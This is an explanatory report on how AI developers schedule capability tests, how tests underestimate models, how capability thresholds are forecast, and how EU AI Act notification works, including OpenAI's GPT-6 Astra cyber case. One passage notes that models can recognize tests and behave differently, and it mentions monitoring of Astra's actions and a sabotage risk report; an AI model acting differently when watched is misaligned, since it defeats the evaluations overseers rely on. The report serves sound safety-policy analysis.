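Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's version history that its latest tests had finished three days late because staff were improving them, and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. A poor test finished on time may give false reassurance, but six months is longer than the invented model's whole training run.

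A rule requiring a test at every fourfold increase in raw compute would also suit that model badly. If the last test came at the end of pre-training, the earlier ones would fall on about days 3, 13 and 51, leaving the longest gap when the model is most capable. Reinforcement learning then adds only 25% to the computation spent on training the model itself and lasts 36 days, so neither part of the 2024 rule would require a test during it. Using effective compute should in principle solve this, because it accounts for better methods, but the developer would have to measure how much the new training had improved the model, which requires the test that the rule is supposed to schedule.

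Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed. These deadlines make it harder to keep a dangerous internal model secret, but they don't guarantee an early test, because the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination.

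In 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set testing intervals similar to Anthropic's. The company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By 2025 it had replaced these intervals with a commitment to test regularly. Its tests have alert thresholds, which a model should trigger if it could reach a "critical capability level" before the next round of testing. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert thresholds. This is more flexible than a fixed interval, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a test was late.

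OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI introduced more automated tests because it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

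OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which is weaker than the Code's requirement of continuous assessment. OpenAI's later and stricter *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, requires a safety review before a model can enter each stage of development. These reviews come just before people or software gain more access to the model, when a warning is most useful. But a long reinforcement learning run may count as one stage, so the developer still needs to test the model during the run.

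The start of training is the earliest possible trigger point, although there is no model to test yet. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 to meet higher safety and security standards first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a law that would require companies to assess their alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model. In such an assessment, a developer can check whether the cluster is secure enough for the abilities it expects the model to have, but it can't confirm that the expectation is right.

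### The GPT-6 Astra case

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level. A model reaches this level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

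On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The tests were only a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation, so that staff could interrupt dangerous activity.

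The threshold was only one reason for the pauses that summer. After the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. The finding of 7 August restricted Astra's development but didn't stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that many Astra workloads were still paused under the new security rules, while others met the rules and continued. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

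OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. A developer that expects to approach a similar threshold needs to reserve chips for monitoring as well as for training.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws or their solutions in training. It therefore built a new version of the benchmark with 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

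OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, 25 days after saying it couldn't rule this out. It released the model two days later, but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

The case supports acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for certainty. OpenAI would otherwise have spent most of August with weaker controls on a model that it later judged to be Critical. But the alarm probably came late, because the company's policy requires stronger safeguards during the development of such a model, and on 7 August some of the work with Astra didn't yet have them. OpenAI didn't announce how much training the tested version had completed or when it had last tested earlier versions, so outsiders can't tell whether an earlier trigger point would have caught the change. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the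 tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI is revising its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of it dates from 2023, when models were far from the critical thresholds. The company also plans to apply stronger safeguards before it scales up post-training.

### How tests mislead

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the testers count the best one. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Repeated attempts matter most in hacking,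 where an attacker can see at once which one worked, and less in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

Developers can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by giving it good tools, many attempts and plenty of running time, and by fine-tuning a copy for the task. They should also record how much each technique raised the score and use those figures to set the safety margin at the next checkpoint. The result is still only a minimum, because failed attempts can't rule out a better method, and someone outside the company may find one after release.

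An accurate score for a checkpoint can also be misleading about the finished product. DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained most of its ability in competition mathematics during reinforcement learning, so a test at the end of pre-training would have given little indication of its final ability. The developer has to test again after each stage and whenever the model gets new tools. Between tests, the developer relies on the safety margin, and a margin based on past models fails if the next one improves faster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

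Anthropic's experience suggests that safety margins are hard to calculate. Its first policy called for a buffer large enough that a model that stayed below the alert threshold would still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company later admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't predict one with confidence using its methods. It relied instead on rough predictions, which it considered acceptable while capabilities improved smoothly. Forecasting may reduce the uncertainty, but it can't replace further testing.

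Models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently in it. Developers can make tests more realistic and look for signs that a model has recognized one, but neither method is certain to reveal the problem.

Tests also stop being useful when models become too capable for them. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test could no longer distinguish it from a still more capable model. Similarly, METR warned in May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Few of those tasks are that long, so success or failure on a handful can change the estimate a great deal.

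Developers can replace a test that has become too easy with harder and more recent problems, as OpenAI did with its 20 new flaws. Newer problems also reduce the chance that the model saw the answers in training, though they become public over time. But a small set gives an imprecise score, since each of the 20 flaws is worth five percentage points. Harder tasks also take longer to write and check. If a task would take an expert a month, measuring human performance on it may alone require about a month of expert time.

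If no available test is hard enough, the developer loses its main evidence that the model is below a threshold. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that ruling out its AI-research threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. A developer in this position can prepare the safeguards for the next tier before settling whether the model has reached it. That may delay a harmless model, but it avoids relying on a test that has become too easy for the model.

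## Forecasting when a capability threshold will be crossed

A developer can have the next tier's safeguards ready in time only if it has some idea of when a model will reach that tier. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to estimate this for every systemic risk for which they have defined tiers. Each company must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached.

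The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. They must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate goes into the company's safety framework, which the company must confirm within four weeks of notifying the European Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

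The Code prescribes no method or standard of accuracy for capability forecasts, so they have no equivalent of the 30% margin for compute. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, has blanks for the dates by which the company estimates a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding its current tier. It also has space for the company's justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty.

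### Why loss is predictable

The oldest forecasting method predicts loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed in 2017 that error falls along regular curves as training data grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for language models, some of them across more than seven orders of magnitude. A common form is:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

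C is the computation used in pre-training. E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, because no model can fully predict text. For example, many different tokens could follow "my sister's name is". The developer estimates E, A and α by training several small models and fitting the curve to their losses.

For example, the developer of the invented model could train small models with up to 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of its planned pre-training. If the largest has a loss of 2.20, and the fit gives E = 1.70 and α = 0.15, the reducible part of the loss is 0.50. A thousand times more computation shrinks that part to about 35% of its size, or 0.18, so the forecast loss for the full model is 1.88.

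Loss is predictable largely because it is an average over millions of tokens. A model may learn a particular fact or rule of grammar suddenly, but each one barely changes the average, and the model learns them at different times, so the many small changes add up to a smooth curve. This explanation is plausible, but researchers have no settled theory of why the curves take this form.

The forecast also assumes that the full run uses the same kind of data and the same training recipe as the small ones. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites a survey that found scaling laws hard to reproduce and sensitive to details such as the fitting procedure. Loss, like perplexity, doesn't show which abilities a model has.

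### From loss to ability: GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI tried to forecast an ability as well as the loss when it trained GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that software can check. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and fitted this curve:

−average of log(pass rate) = b · C^(−k)

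The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks as large as a rise from 10% to 100%, so the curve shows progress in small models that an ordinary score would hide. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before training ended. The forecast was close for the group whose results OpenAI plotted and almost as close for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

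This was an impressive result for 2023, but the method works only for abilities that small models already show occasionally. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. On a task such as breaking out of a well-protected browser, every small model would probably score zero. The report also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

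*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast Llama 3's accuracy in two steps. Meta first used small models, trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, to predict how likely a larger model was to produce the text of the correct answer. It then converted that likelihood into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Meta tested the method on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The forecast for the largest Llama 3 model was only slightly too low, even though that model used about 3,800 times as much computation as the largest of the small models.

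The intermediate step helps because the likelihood of the correct answer can rise while accuracy is still no better than guessing. But fitting the second curve requires some models that already do well on the task, and Meta used its older Llama 2 models for this. For an ability that no existing model has, the developer can predict the likelihood but not the accuracy it corresponds to.

### Borrowing other companies' models

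A developer that can't afford many small runs can fit its curve to models that others have released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) does this with about 100 public models. Their designs and training data differ, so a single curve from computation to ability would fit badly. But their scores on standard tests are closely correlated, and a few underlying measures capture most of the differences between models. How much these measures improve with added computation varies between model families, but their relationship to performance on a harder task is similar across families.

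The developer then predicts general ability from computation, using the model family's own rate, and predicts performance on the task from general ability. Ruan and colleagues found that simple tests predicted how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents, and that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed smooth S-shaped curves. The method is attractive to a smaller developer because it can learn from existing models stronger than its own, which a company at the frontier cannot do.

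Public models also differ in how much post-training they have had. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can produce large differences between models with similar training computation, and cites evidence that training on test-like tasks can make scores look more predictable. It therefore estimates an upper boundary that only the best models at each level of computation reach. This boundary suits a safety forecast better than an average does, because the developer needs to know how capable its model could become with good post-training.

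### The dispute over abrupt gains

All these methods assume that developers can predict how an ability will grow by testing small models. Wei, Tay and colleagues questioned this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 FLOP scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. A developer that had tested only the models below that level would have seen no trend to extend.

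Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. If an answer has five tokens and all must be right, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the fifth power. As accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy on whole answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. They found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other based on multiple choice. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jump largely disappeared.

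*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that carefully chosen metrics make measured progress less irregular but don't remove every jump. Some abilities seem to appear only once a model's loss falls below a certain level, even under metrics that give partial credit.

An attacker gains little from an attack that fails at the last step, so the relevant measure of harm is how often the whole attack succeeds. That rate can rise abruptly even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. For example, if an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 97% raises the chance of full success from 12% to 54%. This calculation is rough, because a real model can often retry a failed step. A developer should therefore track the success rate of each step, which gives earlier warning, but base the model's risk tier on the rate of full success.

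Scores on multiple-choice tests, which are common in biology, are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) examined five model families on 12 such tests. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 30% is right if the strongest alternative has 25%, and wrong if it has 35%. To predict the score, a developer therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change with scale too. The probability of the correct answer is much easier to forecast, so a developer should record it alongside the score for every checkpoint.

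### How often downstream forecasts work

Lourie and colleagues checked how common the failures are. They went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and asked whether performance on each followed a simple curve:

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

Here x is a measure of the model's prediction error on a fixed sample of text, y is its performance on the task, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth way. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

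Small experimental choices could also change the result. When Lourie and colleagues measured prediction error on computer code instead of web text, the ranking of two training data sets on one task reversed. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, showed an irregular pattern in one study and a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In one study, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

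The 39% figure is not the chance that a forecast for a leading model will be right. The models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters in Gadre's study, and many tasks may have been too hard for any of them. Lourie and colleagues also relied on data from existing studies and expect that better techniques could make the curves more reliable. Gadre and colleagues had forecast the average over a group of tasks quite well, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. But an average is little help for a risk tier, since each tier concerns a particular ability.

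At the end of 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reported a more optimistic result. It found that accuracy on 12 popular benchmarks followed a simple power law in training computation across 130 experiments with a fixed number of training tokens per parameter. It also offers an extended formula for other ratios. Its largest models had 17 billion parameters and trained on 350 billion tokens, using about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The invented model uses 200 times as much computation for pre-training and four times as many tokens per parameter.

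These findings are compatible because a curve can be reliable in one carefully controlled setting and fail when the setting changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 finding that loss corresponds to ability across different model sizes, designs and even tokenizers, provided the pre-training data stays the same. The developer of the invented model should therefore use the same share of synthetic data in its small runs as in the full one. Otherwise it could forecast the loss correctly but misjudge what the model can do.

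Another approach is to use a trained neural network instead of a single formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the histories of public checkpoints to predict how a model's accuracy would change with further training. Its average error on 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families it hadn't seen. An average error that small would be very useful for planning, but it is little evidence of how well the network would predict the one task on which a sudden gain would put a model in a higher tier. A developer would also find it hard to explain to a regulator why the network predicted a particular score.

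### What a compute trend leaves out

A forecast based on training computation also misses gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained two years later with the same computation would perform as if it had used eight times as much.

Post-training causes a more immediate forecasting error. In the invented model's hacking tests, the success rate rose from 10% to 18% in the second half of pre-training, as total training compute grew from 5.2 × 10^24 to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Extending a straight line through those two results gives a forecast of 22% at 10.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model scored 46%, because reinforcement learning improved its hacking far more per operation than pre-training had.

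The time allowed for each attempt and the tools the model has also affect the score, so a forecast should state both. If the developer later raises the time limit, the forecast no longer applies, even if training went to plan.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning and agents

Early results from reinforcement learning can help developers forecast later ones. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on mathematics problems, and developers can in principle fit the same kind of curve to scores on a risk test. The invented model scores 18% before reinforcement learning, 34% after 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP and 41% after 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. With the steepness B set to 1, the curve through these points has a ceiling of 59% and predicts a score of 45% at the end of the stage, compared with an actual score of 46%.

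The ceiling is much less certain than this success suggests. Chance can move each of these scores by about 7 points. If the true values were 31% and 44% instead of 34% and 41%, the results would lie on a straight line with no ceiling, and the forecast for the end of the stage would be 57%. If they were 37% and 38%, the ceiling would be 39%. The developer can use the curve to plan the next test but shouldn't rely on the ceiling to rule out a crossing.

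Agents' performance is harder to forecast because it depends on the software around the model. METR's template lists one attempt, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues. They compared six methods by checking how well each would have predicted the scores of 38 existing models. They then forecast scores on agent tasks in two steps, predicting a model's general rating from its release date and its agent score from that rating.

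Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while agents with simple tools would reach 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the first figure was a little too high. The second was much too low, since several models had passed 70% with a minimal set of tools by then. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method didn't account for models that reason for longer, which probably explains part of the error.

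This method forecasts a date without using a company's training plans. It is useful for the Code's timeline, which covers future models as well as the current one, but the date applies to the field's leading developers. A developer that is usually a year behind them could add a year to that date, as long as it checks that the gap isn't closing.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In 2021, forecasters recruited by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%.

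Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also underestimated how soon an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records on earlier forecasting questions. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

One of the institute's later panels forecast a capability closer to the thresholds developers have to watch. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), most participants expected no model to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test before 2030. Tests indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A developer that had planned its biological safeguards around the panel's forecast would have been about five years late. In 2026 the institute concluded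 from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Trends fitted to test results have been more accurate than these panels, but they have also needed frequent correction. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later revised that estimate to 4.7 months. By the time it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, newer models had exceeded that trend as well.

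Doubling every eight months multiplies the length of tasks that models can complete by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Only a few models at the end of the series determine the recent rate, so one unusually strong release can change it considerably. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, because a real target may have defenders who react to an attack.

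This record is a reason to give earlier dates more weight than past trends alone would suggest, but it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. The forecasts that people remember and check are often the ones that were badly wrong, and the agent forecast for software repair shows that extrapolating a trend can also slightly overestimate progress.

### A threshold three doublings away

The effect of these revisions is easiest to see with a tier based on task length. The August 2025 version of METR's template has one for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The leading models of 2026 are probably past this level, but a smaller developer's model may not be.

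Imagine a company whose best model can manage one-hour challenges. The time to the threshold is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current length)

Going from one-hour to eight-hour challenges takes three doublings. If better tools or more attempts would show that the model can already manage two-hour challenges, only two doublings remain.

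| Doubling time | From one hour (three doublings) | From two hours (two doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 16 months |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |

The UK institute's revision of the doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months brings the crossing forward by ten months, while shortening it further to 4 months brings the crossing forward by only two more. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, underestimating the current model by a factor of two means the crossing comes about five months earlier than forecast. At the faster rates, such an error therefore matters more than a further small change in the trend, and the company may gain more from a better test than from a more sophisticated forecast.

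The rate may also change. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles once in eight months and then every 4.7 months, the trend reaches the threshold after about 17 months. Ability also rises in steps, because companies train models one at a time. If the trend reaches the threshold in month 14, a company that finishes a new model every six months will cross it with the model it finishes in month 12, if that one is slightly better than the trend, or with the next one in month 18.

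### What a usable forecast contains

The company has to turn the table into a range with probabilities. It might put the chance of crossing at 10% within eight months, 50% within 14 and 90% within 24. These probabilities are judgements rather than outputs of the fitted trends, and the company should explain them. For instance, it might say it chose an early 10% date because its tests may understate the model's capabilities and most past forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred.

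The range is more useful than the median because safeguards take time to build. If the company needs six months to prepare them and plans for the median, it starts in month eight and finishes in month 14, when there is an even chance that the model has already crossed the threshold. To be ready by the 10% date, it has to start in month two. Starting early costs money if the crossing comes late, but the company can begin with the measures that take longest, such as securing the cluster, and leave the quick ones until later.

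A forecast's assumptions should be specific enough for someone to notice when they fail. "Progress continues at recent rates" is too vague. The company could write that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four to eight months, that its own models keep up with this trend, that reinforcement learning takes no more than a fifth of training computation, and that each attempt at a task is limited to a day. If a team then proposes twice as much reinforcement learning, the company knows it has to redo the forecast.

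The forecast also needs a date for revision. The Code requires signatories to assess their framework every 12 months after the model goes on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The assessment has to consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months. With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon of a company's models could grow from one hour to eight between two annual assessments. A sensible company would revise the forecast after every new model and every major round of post-training, and at least every few months.

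These revisions can gradually show which trend fits. After four months, a model should manage 1.4-hour tasks if the doubling time is eight months, or two-hour tasks if it is four months. A single test can easily be wrong by more than that difference. After eight months, the predictions are two hours and four hours, which are easier to tell apart. Under METR's template, companies would also tell outside evaluators whether a model's abilities broadly match what trends and scaling laws predicted, so that an unexpected jump prompts further testing.

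Finally, the company should decide in advance what it will do if the forecast proves wrong. It could commit to stop extending access to a model and to bring in specialists if the model completes four-hour challenges before month eight. METR goes further in its tier for sabotage by a model, where evidence that task length no longer predicts what models can do on their own is enough to place a model in the tier and require all its safeguards. Because such a rule burdens the company when a forecast fails, it gives the company a reason to notice the failure early and to keep looking for better measures while the old one still works.

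## Notifying the Commission and keeping the records

Once the developer of the hypothetical model approves the longer reinforcement learning stage on day 75, it has to tell the European Commission that the model will cross the threshold. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a notification "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the compute threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The developer must therefore notify the Commission by day 89 at the latest.

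A developer has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. One that keeps a ledger already has the figure and the method, so it could notify within a few days and would struggle to justify taking the full two weeks.

The systemic-risk duties start when a model crosses the threshold, rather than when the developer notifies the Commission. The hypothetical model crosses on day 89, so a developer that notifies on day 77 has twelve days to finish its risk procedures and tighten security.

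### Models that are still in training

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer may have to notify before training is complete, even though the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. When the rules took effect in August 2025, the Commission expected notifications even from companies that were only planning to train such a model for the EU market. This reading fits Article 52, under which the duty to notify begins when a company learns that a model will cross the threshold. Such a duty would make little sense if it covered only finished products.

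The duty can also apply to a model kept inside the company. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

The guidelines don't make clear what a developer should do if it hasn't yet decided whether to offer the model in Europe. Notifying is safer, because a developer that didn't notify and later released the model there would have to explain why it hadn't reported crossing the threshold when it had known months earlier.

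### When a crossing "becomes known"

Article 52 doesn't specify who has to know that a model will cross the threshold, or how certain they have to be. According to the European Commission, a notification may be due before this is certain, once the developer can reasonably foresee that the threshold is "reasonably likely to be met".

The guidelines are easy to apply when a developer has a single compute estimate, because it then either notifies the Commission or continues monitoring. The hypothetical developer has a range of 8.3 to 11.9 × 10^24 FLOP, with a central estimate of 9.4 × 10^24.

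A developer can't be required to notify the Commission just because part of the range lies above the threshold. With the 30% margin that the Commission allows, every estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 would then require a notification, and the instruction to keep monitoring would no longer apply to the models closest to the threshold. A developer also can't wait until it is certain, because the words "reasonably likely" would then have no effect. The texts don't specify a probability between these extremes. Some readers would take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others a chance of one in three.

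Under the original plan, the developer has finished generating the synthetic data by the start of pre-training and recorded 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for it. Pre-training should add 7.2 × 10^24. That leaves 1.2 × 10^24 below the threshold for reinforcement learning, twice the planned amount, so the developer has to estimate how likely this stage is to use more than double its planned compute. If that happened with one of its last four models, the developer can defend a decision not to notify yet. If it happened with three of them, the planned figure was not the developer's best judgement, and it should notify before pre-training starts.

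A reasonable policy is to notify the Commission once a crossing seems more likely than not, and to contact the AI Office informally when it seems less likely. The Office encourages such contact during training. Developers who notify too late can be fined. Early notification takes some paperwork and attention, and the guidelines describe no procedure for withdrawing it if the model ends up below the threshold, but the duties don't apply unless the model crosses it.

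**The decision to extend.** On day 75 the crossing becomes part of the approved plan, so the company can hardly deny knowing about it. The date when the company knew would be less clear if the team had asked for the extension on day 70 and managers had taken five days to agree. If managers usually grant such requests, the crossing would arguably have been "reasonably likely" on day 70, and the deadline would be day 84. It is also unclear whether an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. A cautious developer would count the two weeks from the day of the request.

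The date of the crossing itself matters when nobody saw it coming. Suppose the developer had kept to its plan and stopped on day 77 at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A month later, it finds an unlogged data-generation job of 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The true total is 10.2 × 10^24, so the model crossed the threshold on about day 73 and the two-week notification period ended on day 87, before anyone had noticed. Article 52 contains no exception for this case. The developer should notify the Commission at once. Mondaq explains that a fine requires an intentional or negligent breach, so the developer's records then become its defence.

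### What the notification contains

A notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The European Commission asks for the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it, including any approximations used where precise information was missing. Developers submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

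On day 77 the hypothetical developer would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain that this is the rounded sum of 9.4 × 10^24 from its records and a forecast 1.2 × 10^24. It would state that it counted 6 operations per parameter per token for training and 2 for generating text, and that it left out steps repeated after hardware failures. It would also disclose that its comparison with the chip records left 0.13 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained. Including that amount would raise the total to 10.7 × 10^24, which still rounds to 1.1 × 10^25.

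Rounding can hide a narrow crossing of the threshold. A forecast of 1.02 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which looks exactly at the threshold, although the presumption applies only above it. In that case the developer should also give the unrounded figure.

### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The most direct way is to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, and that the presumption of systemic risk is therefore wrong in this case. Because the model may not be finished, the European Commission accepts both actual benchmark results and forecasts, for example from scaling analyses. It also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects the model's abilities, such as its design, training data, training techniques and the tools it will use.

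The developer bears the burden of proof. Its arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, which is more than raising a doubt. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

That last point helps the invented developer. Its total training compute is only 6% above the threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times as much in 2024. The developer could submit its latest checkpoint's scores beside those of the leading models, with a forecast of its scores at the end of training.

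The forecast is the weak part of this case. The developer extended reinforcement learning because scores were still rising. A few results are also too little to rely on, since chance errors of 7 points in its hacking tests were enough to move the predicted final score from under 40% to 57%. A forecast is convincing if the gap to the leading models is much larger than the forecast's likely error. The Commission also has reason to ask how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities, because weak testing helps a company that wants an exemption. The developer should therefore test with the same tools and number of attempts as in its safety tests.

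Under the guidelines, a developer may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities, but they give no example of an argument that would succeed. The argument can't rely on existing or planned safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the developer has to keep assessing and reducing. If safeguards counted, a company could escape the duties by installing a filter against dangerous requests, and would then have no duty under these rules to maintain it.

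Contesting a classification doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it sends a draft decision first, and the developer can see its file and respond. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The guidelines set no deadline for either decision, so the developer should budget for full compliance in the meantime.

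An acceptance can also be temporary. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information it submitted turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. If the decision relied on a forecast, an unexpectedly high score in the final tests could count as a substantial change. The Commission can also designate the model later on other grounds. After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

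Article 52, as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's guidance page for developers explains how to submit a notification but doesn't name any model that a developer has notified or the Commission has designated. An outside estimate that a model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP is not evidence that its developer notified the Commission.

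### The other records

Article 53 of the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex XI. This documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model, and includes the training compute and energy use. The AI Office can request it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that national authorities can ask the Office to obtain information for them.

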